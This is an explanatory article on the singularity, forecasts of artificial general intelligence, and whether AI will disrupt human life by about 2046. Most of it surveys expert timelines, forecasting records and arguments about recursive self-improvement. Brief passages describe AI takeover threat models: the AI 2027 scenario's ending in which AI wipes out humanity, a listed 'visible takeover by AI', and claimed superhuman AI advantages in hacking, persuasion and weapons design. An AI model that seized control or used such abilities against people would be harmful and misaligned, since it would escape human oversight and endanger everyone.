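# The singularity, timelines to artificial general intelligence, and the case that human life will not be disrupted within twenty years

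## What the singularity is, and what disruption within twenty years would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that life before it is a poor guide to life after it. In most accounts, it begins when people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than they are at designing machines, and machines do the designing from then on. Some researchers expect this to start in 2027. Others think it is decades away, doubt that it will come as a sudden jump, or expect it to reach ordinary life slowly if it comes at all. The boldest doubters hold that AI will not disrupt human life within twenty years (by about 2046). Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "singularity" and "disruption" mean, and people have used "singularity" in at least three senses.

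### Three ideas under one name

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes towards infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history. Recalling a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann, he wrote that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thinks von Neumann meant normal technical progress rather than superhuman minds.

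In an early sketch, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending more to build one with that of a human baby, and slightly more again for that of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make,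 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument gives a reason to think that the machine could improve on itself, but it includes no estimate of how much each generation would improve on the last or how long each would take. If the first redesign yields a 10% gain, the second 5%, and each later one half the gain before it, the machine will keep improving, but its total gain will level off at about 21%. An explosion requires gains that stay the same size or grow from one round to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out as formal premises, which makes such gaps easier to find.

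Vinge accepted Good's runaway and concluded that we could not predict what would follow it. Animals adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that far beyond ours would put us in the animals' position, so at that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge expected this between 2005 and 2030. He thought it could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

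Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, bases a different argument for the singularity on trends in technology generally. He believes these trends follow a "law of accelerating returns", in which each advance supplies tools for the next, so progress is exponential. He claims that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, and infers that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (The sum works if each decade counts at the pace reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is a little over 20,000.) He expects human and machine intelligence to merge by 2045.

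A quantity that doubles every eight years is finite at every date, so an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. To reach infinity at a definite date, the doubling times have to shrink: if they are eight years, then four, then two, then one, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. Real processes hit physical limits well before that, but the difference in shape still matters. Kurzweil grants that his growth rates stay finite and says only that they will look vertical to unenhanced humans. If Good's feedback loop is strong enough, its doubling times shrink.

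Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who sides with Good, distinguished the three ideas, which support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 requires a confident prediction about a world with superhuman minds, and the strong version of Vinge's claim rules out such predictions. It also assumes that the trend will keep its pace after much faster minds have taken over the research, which Good's argument gives reason to doubt. Evidence against one idea may therefore not count against the others. A stall in chip progress would badly weaken the case for Kurzweil's law, but would do much less to weaken an argument about software that improves software.

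### The terms, and why dates move with them

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a skilled human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, collects eight definitions, from OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" to systems that match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best human experts in nearly every field. The AI researcher Genewein, whose views HeadTopics' *ジェネワイン氏が警鐘* summarises in Japanese, sets a higher bar, requiring AI that consistently beats whole groups of experts on problems that would take them years. *Full automation* is the state in which machines can do every job,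 including physical ones such as plumbing and nursing, more cheaply than people.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A mild form already exists, since AI systems write code and generate training data for their successors. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating and many years' gains arrive in a short time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the types by what the AI has to improve. In a *software-only explosion*, better algorithms and data are enough, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, AI might still produce an explosion by also designing better chips, or by both designing the chips and building the factories that make them. Software has the shortest delays, because a new generation only requires training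 a new model, and new factories have the longest.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a probability distribution over years. People often report only one number from it, such as the most likely year or the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027 because they then considered that the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were somewhat later, because a long tail of late dates puts the median after the most likely year.

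Forecasts also depend on what the AI has to be able to do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by some of the same forecasters, gives different odds for two milestones over the same period. They thought a "superhuman AI researcher" was likely to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

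Surveys show much larger gaps. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to defend, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that does every task better can do every job. The gap reflects how people respond to the wording of survey questions more than a difference between two technologies.

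Other timelines start or end at different events. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists some that people conflate when they talk about "timelines": the first system with a given ability, the first large effect on the physical world, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. A forecast that gives a date without defining the event cannot be proved wrong. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) makes this complaint about the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report*, which grades its own past predictions and in October 2026 forecast "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI.

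### What would count as disruption

Sceptics also need to define their claim precisely, because "life will go on much as before" is as vague as "everything will change". Vinge described a failed singularity in which hardware improvement would flatten out and engineers would own very powerful machines that never "woke up". Those signs would appear in laboratories, but a claim about human life needs markers drawn from human life, and the table below suggests five. Their thresholds are conventions, and the gaps between the columns are deliberate because some outcomes would be unclear.

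| Marker | Life goes on | Disruption by about 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| World economic growth | Averages up to 5% a year | 10% a year or more, three years running |
| Adults in paid work | Share drifts with ageing and schooling | Share falls by a quarter or more from its 2026 level in most large economies |
| Life expectancy | Rises by up to five years | Rises by ten years or more, or falls by five |
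| Use of time | Changes about as large as the smartphone's | A typical adult's hours of paid work or study fall by half |
| Catastrophe | Accidents and attacks that societies absorb | A disaster that kills 1% of humanity, or a lasting loss of human control over governments or armed forces |

Each marker counts only if AI is a main cause. A pandemic of natural origin would disrupt life without settling anything about the singularity.

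Growth is the easiest marker to argue about because differences in the annual rate compound. At a growth rate of *g*, an economy's output multiplies by (1 + *g*)²⁰ over twenty years. At 2% a year the multiple is about 1.5, which most people would experience as ordinary life with better products. At 12% it is about 10, equal to some 115 years of growth at 2%. At 30% it is about 190, or some 265 years' worth. Forecasters have set the threshold at different rates. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate about when growth in the United States will pass 5% a year. Sarma and colleagues note that "transformative AI" often means a tenfold acceleration in growth, which would raise a 3% rate to 30%. The 10% threshold in the table falls between these. China grew at roughly that rate for three decades after 1978, and it would be strange to call daily life there undisturbed.

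A twenty-year average can also hide a late break in growth. Eighteen years of 3% growth followed by two years of 30% multiply output by 2.9, the same as a steady 5.4%, but 2046 would feel very different in the two cases. This is why the test uses three consecutive years, though it would still miss a break that began in 2045.

The other markers can also mislead. Output could soar while most of it consisted of chips and power stations for making more chips, with little reaching households, so growth would refute the sceptical thesis only if another marker supported it. Changes in time use are also weak evidence alone, since a school reform could halve study hours. Life expectancy, which statisticians compute from current death rates, would rise as soon as a treatment saved lives on a large scale, but it would not reflect a cure still in clinical trials in 2046. A collapse in paid work, a jump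 in life expectancy or a catastrophe would each be enough to refute the thesis. A world in which AI had cured most cancers and ended most employment would count as disrupted even if it were pleasant.

### Three questions that divide the parties

Most of the disagreement is about when AGI will come, whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion, and how fast its effects will reach ordinary life. Sarma and colleagues similarly divide the disagreements into capability, takeoff and diffusion (the spread of a technology from invention into products, firms and habits). They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

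A doubter can base the case on any one of these, but some support it better than others. If AGI comes after 2046, the other two questions hardly matter for the period, except that AI short of AGI might still put many people out of work. Doubters who expect a late arrival can cite Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than the popular forecasts imply. Growth, employment and life expectancy might stay in the left-hand column for a long time if AGI comes soon but hospitals, firms and regulators adopt it slowly. Slow adoption offers less protection against catastrophe, because a dangerous system in one company's data centre can do harm even if no household has bought it.

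Denying that there will be an intelligence explosion is the weakest argument against disruption when used alone, because AI that improved only at its present pace could still disrupt a great deal. According to HeadTopics, Genewein thinks it is unclear whether recursive self-improvement would accelerate without limit, since each advance speeds up the next but further advances get harder to find. He nevertheless estimates that the number of AI agents the world can run, at today's level of ability, may well grow more than a thousandfold by 2030. In his view, cheap and plentiful cognitive work could by itself change knowledge work and the whole economy. His estimate extrapolates trends in chips, algorithms and investment, any of which could slow. Still, anyone who doubts that AI will disrupt human life has to explain why this growth wouldn't do so, even without runaway self-improvement.

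The answers also depend on one another, so it is a mistake to put a probability on each and multiply. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI comes in good time before 2046, a 50% chance that an explosion then follows, and a 60% chance that the effects of AGI reach ordinary life by 2046. These invented numbers multiply to 21%, which would favour the sceptic. But the 60% is an average of two cases. The chance might be 80% after an explosion, since machines might design their own products and help to install them, and 40% without one. The probability that AGI arrives in time and causes disruption is then 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 42%. If there is also a 10% chance of disruption when AGI does not arrive in time, that adds 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points. The total is 45%, more than double the first figure.

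The dependence can also support the sceptic's case. If experiments in the physical world prove slow and hard to automate, that would delay AGI, weaken the intelligence explosion and hold back new medicines and factories. If AGI first appears in 2043, only three of the twenty years remain for everything else to happen.

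## Forecasts of AGI, past and present

In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Doubters often cite Simon because he knew the field as well as anyone and because his forecast, like theirs, covered twenty years. Other early forecasts were too optimistic. As Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recall in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Alan Turing thought in 1950 that by 2000 machines would pass for human in 30% of test conversations. The scientists behind the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, expected to come close to AGI in a few months.

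Pessimists did no better. Nine years after Dartmouth, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. In a talk, Armstrong compares the two errors and concludes that forecasters should widen their error bars, which doesn't mean predicting later dates.

The deadlines for Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts have not passed yet. Vinge's window of 2005–2030 ends in four years. Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human, by 2029. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in 2045, nineteen years from now.

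### The twenty-year habit

The best-known study of such predictions began at the Singularity Institute, where two researchers searched the literature from 1950 onwards. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Vinge's window would therefore count as 2017, 24 years after he wrote. Armstrong and Sotala then measured how far ahead each date lay. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in a similar way. A rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

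Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed with her. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had misread one that recorded how each person arrived at the date, and so counted Good, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks in both the expert and non-expert groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them, the groups did differ. People working on AGI placed 54% of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else, who put half their dates more than 75 years ahead. The groups are small, but it is no surprise that people who choose to work on AGI expect it soonest.

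The dates still bunched together after the correction. Of the 95 dates, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, where an even spread over the next 75 years would have put about 13. If forecasters always predict AGI twenty years ahead, the predicted date moves from 1990 for someone writing in 1970 to 2020 for someone writing in 2000, even though the field has had thirty more years to work on the problem. That looks more like a habit than a reading of the evidence. Armstrong and Sotala mention the usual explanation, that a date about twenty years away makes forecasters' work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them in their present jobs.

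Still, this is weak evidence. Almost two-thirds of the dates fell outside the band. The database also consists of public statements, and people who expect AGI to be far off are less likely to publish a prediction. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion post on forecasting AI, compares surveys with public statements by similar people and finds that the surveys gave dates up to 23 years later, though it describes the comparison as very cursory. The resemblance to failed predictions is weak evidence too. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 42 years ahead, so the failed predictions were necessarily those with nearer dates.

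A forecast of "twenty years" made out of habit is uninformative about when AGI will arrive, so it is not evidence that AGI will arrive later than that. Anyone who thinks AGI will not arrive by 2046 needs some other reason.

### What groups of forecasters expect now

Surveys give a better check on whether the date keeps receding, because they put the same question to a defined group every few years. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest survey, conducted in December 2024. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, lists the median dates by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2061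 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The predicted date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so researchers as a group have not simply kept saying "twenty years".

The sample has weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Nobody knows whether replies from the other 90% would have made the median forecast earlier or later. AI Impacts' researchers also think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its participants. If such staff expect AGI sooner than academics do, the median is too late.

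The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, and puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives a median year of 2050 for the experts. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, has two questions about AGI, and the dates below come from the July 2026 copy of its question list. In the newest and smallest poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report.

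| Group and date | Sample | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers, split between two wordings | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | As above | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panellists agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
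| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | As above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | One system passes a Turing test and a test of everyday language reasoning, does well on a US school-leaving maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | One system passes a two-hour hostile Turing test, broad exams and a programming test, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
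| Cybernews, as reported by Playtech, October 2026 | 103 researchers | One system does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 47% say now or within two years, 66% within five |

The three earliest medians from researchers and panels fall 18 to 24 years after the groups gave them, within Armstrong and Sotala's band. That may be a coincidence, since the AI Impacts median has been getting earlier and may be in the band only temporarily. If it is still twenty years away in 2035, the old explanation will be more plausible.

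80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an earlier review of five groups of forecasters, found that all five had moved their dates earlier and that none looked especially reliable. Everything in the table also predates November 2026, when METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on progress inside the AI company Anthropic. Several prominent forecasters then shortened their timelines. Zvi, who reviewed their revisions, thinks there is slightly less than an even chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He also thinks many of the revisions were late corrections, based on things the companies had been saying for months. These forecasters already expected AGI early, so their new dates are a poor guide to how far a broad panel would move.

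### How the question changes the answer

The gap between the two AI Impacts medians has shrunk from over a century in the 2022 survey to 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but the project's researchers say they do not know why it is so large. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that each respondent sees only one of the two questions, so no respondent has to reconcile the conflicting answers.

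Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date includes the time it takes to put machines to work. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports when respondents think all occupations will become *automatable*, meaning that machines could do them, whether or not they are deployed. Deployment probably would not account for 56 years anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, gives a median of 2034 for AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and an even chance that it will be doing half of them within ten years after that. The difference in wording is a likelier explanation. "Every task" suggests a list of problems, many of which computers already solve, while "every occupation" may make people think of the last surgeon or nursery teacher and how long that person could keep the job.

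A doubter can cite 2098 and a believer 2042 from the same survey, so neither number should be cited alone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools answers to both wordings from an earlier round and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On the "every task" wording, the latest respondents think machines will more likely than not reach that point by 2046, whereas the pooled figures put the chance at about one in five.

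Definitions also differ in how capable a system must be. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The Forecasting Research Institute requires performance in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical profession. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work, so the same respondents would presumably expect AI that could do all cognitive work before 2042. The Metaculus dates are earliest partly because the tests are narrow. A system might pass all of them and still be unable to run an accounts department for a year. Sarma and colleagues report that, even with a fixed definition, the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

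The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 carries the condition "if before 2100", so it applies only to that 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, with another 40% between 2050 and 2100 and 20% for later or never. If the second 40% is spread evenly over the fifty years, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2062. This calculation treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all. A typical expert on this panel would then put slightly less than 40% on AGI by 2046, which helps the doubter's case but leaves a large chance that it is wrong.

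The dates in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A world war or a long ban on AI research would therefore delay AGI without making the survey respondents wrong, and someone who doubts the dates because they expect either event does not necessarily disagree with the respondents.

If a panel decides whether AGI exists, its members may take years to agree about a system that is already running, or they may agree too early. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said AGI already exists. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's… (2025)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises another of the panel's questions, which offered three scenarios for 2030. The slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so a respondent who expected much less had no suitable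 answer. The question also asked respondents what share of the panel would choose each scenario, so their answers were forecasts of colleagues' opinions. The institute later changed its report to make that clear.

### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasts of AGI cannot be scored until it arrives or the dates pass, but people have also forecast test results, revenue and economic effects for 2025 and 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares eighteen months of such forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, included his own forecasts. The table's figures come from his article, except the odds for the mathematics olympiad, which come from a tournament the institute held in 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

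| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
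| Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters: 2.3%; experts: 8.6% | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
| An unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026; mathematicians have yet to confirm it |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
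| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the general public predicted the slowest progress, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it on both of the tests he forecast. His only forecast that may prove too high is his median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

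Todd has a stake in this result, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he did not write the panel's questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the panel, also acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

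Several of the misses share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend held, so his forecasts were too low on several measures. Had it faded, they would have been too high on the same measures, and sceptics could have cited those errors in support of their own view. He also misread early scores. When a score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

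Epoch AI, the research group that maintains FrontierMath, reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) that it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Removing faulty problems raises the highest achievable score, so the better test may explain part of the surprise, but it can hardly explain why a target for 2030 was reached in 2026.

Company leaders come out of Todd's comparison fairly well. He thinks they were too optimistic, but only slightly: things they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that records prominent predictions and uses language models to check its verdicts, is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as misses:

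- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training them.

The two accounts differ mostly in how they score forecasts. Pass-or-fail grading counts a date missed by six months the same as one missed by thirty years, while Todd's rule allows for a delay of a year or so. The ledger's sample is also tiny and drawn from the most prominent claims. Its only correct forecast is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, which most forecasters had thought very unlikely.

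*AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, has been more accurate so far than its reputation among sceptics would suggest. Todd reports that the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario, compared it with events and found that things have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. If events continued at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, those it places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

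The grade gives only limited support to that extrapolation. The forecasters graded their own work, and only the early part of the scenario. In the scenario, progress becomes extreme only after AI takes over AI research, and events up to autumn 2026 cannot show whether that step would work as described. A forecaster who expected steady, rapid progress with no intelligence explosion could have earned much the same grade.

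Hinton claimed that software would read scans better than doctors, and from this he drew a conclusion about jobs. The ledger counts his forecast as a miss because of that conclusion. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and a shortage persists. Todd's table shows the same split between ability and economic effect on a larger scale. Forecasts of modest technical progress were wrong, but forecasts of little effect on GDP and employment were right.

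### What eighteen months can say about twenty years

The past eighteen months are strong evidence against the sceptical view that AI progress was about to stall in 2025. They are not evidence of whether the trend will continue until AGI arrives in the 2030s or stop in 2030, because progress so far would have looked the same in either case. Most people who doubt that AGI will arrive by 2046 expect the obstacle to appear later, in abilities that current tests do not measure.

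There is little reason to expect the experts' AGI forecast to be wrong by the same factor as Todd's forecast for FrontierMath. Todd expected AI models to take more than four years to reach a score on the benchmark that they nearly reached in thirteen months. If the experts' median of 2050 were also wrong by a factor of about four, AGI would come in roughly six years, around 2032. But Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and FrontierMath, released in late 2024, fits that pattern. AGI requires machines to do nearly all cognitive work, including the tasks that turn out to be hardest, and there is no comparable list of past cases for estimating how long those tasks will take.

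In surveys, which supply a longer record, AI researchers' median date for "every task" has moved earlier three times in a row, by nineteen years in total, to 2042. People who weigh evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so three revisions in the same direction suggest that the researchers had been reacting too slowly. If they still are, 2042 is also too late. But twelve of the nineteen years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after the release of ChatGPT, which is closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones.

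The correct forecast about GDP and jobs is just as hard to use as evidence, because both sides made it. Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility but also wrote that most of the economy would continue as normal "for a while". People who think AI will take decades to spread also expected little change at first. World growth of 10% a year for three years could begin as late as 2044 and still fall within the twenty-year period.

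Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and a date for AGI gives almost none. Forecasts for 2027 should be more informative than those for 2026, because forecasters disagree about 2027. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely that year unless people deliberately slow down, while the experts' median forecast for AGI is 2050. The arrival of such a system in 2027 would be strong evidence against the slow forecasts. Its absence would be weaker evidence against the fast ones, since even Zvi, who takes 2027 seriously, says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

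## The case for superintelligence before 2030

People who expect superintelligence before 2030 mostly base their forecasts on AI taking over AI research. They claim that AI will soon match the people who build it, and that it will master other fields within a year or two after that. They do not claim that today's systems nearly match experts in fields such as law, medicine or film editing.

### The argument step by step

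The argument begins with programming. The writer Dean Ball set out its assumptions in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. The first is that AI research consists largely of tasks such as making software run faster and designing and testing experiments, and that much of this work is essentially programming. The second is that AI models are approaching a high level of human competence. The third is that staff at the leading companies are telling the truth when they say that AI already writes much of their code.

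Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the assumption about competence in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). He cites METR's *time horizons*, which are the lengths of tasks that AIs complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. The horizon was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026, an increase of about 1,400 times. AIs' most impressive feats tend to be on tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AIs completing very large programming projects of this kind, but treats projects that need new ideas as a separate category.

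New ideas matter for the next step, in which AI takes over the research itself. AI still lags behind people in what forecasters call *research taste*, the skill of knowing which ideas to try and which experiments to run. Once AI catches up, a company could run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, day and night. Ball expected each leading company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

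Those researchers would build better researchers, and progress would accelerate. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast popular in the AI industry, imagines as much progress in one year as there was between OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, or about six times the average pace of those years. METR estimates that the current pace at Anthropic is about twice the historical rate, so it would have to triple to match Patel's scenario.

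Automated researchers would then work on the weaknesses of present systems, above all how slowly they learn. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed vastly more data to train its self-driving cars. The 20 hours leave out the roughly sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning to see and move. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI will close the gap in learning efficiency quickly because human brains show that it is possible. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could learn law or medicine as a bright student does, but far faster and in many copies.

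The last step is for AI to act in the world. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks superhuman AI would have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design (Hinton Lectures, November 2026). Heavy industry would probably take longer. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) points out that AI that designs its own successors still needs data centres, equipment and electricity. Clark cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thinks that by 2036 AI could run the mines, factories and robots it needs without any human labour.

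### *AI 2027* and its authors' moving dates

*AI 2027* describes this scenario month by month. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, summarises it in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

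The scenario treats programming as only one part of AI research. In March 2027 its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before because the other parts of the work hold progress back. The intelligence explosion comes when AI takes over those parts as well. Meanwhile, the American government starts working with the AI companies much as it does with defence contractors. China steals the leading model and stays almost level, and the two countries race. In one of the scenario's two endings, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down in time for people to keep control.

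Eli Lifland, another author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had chosen detail over likelihood, since a specific story is less likely to come true than a vague one. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 when it published. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

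The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since moved their dates both earlier and later. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, in large part because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news reports of the change contained substantial errors.

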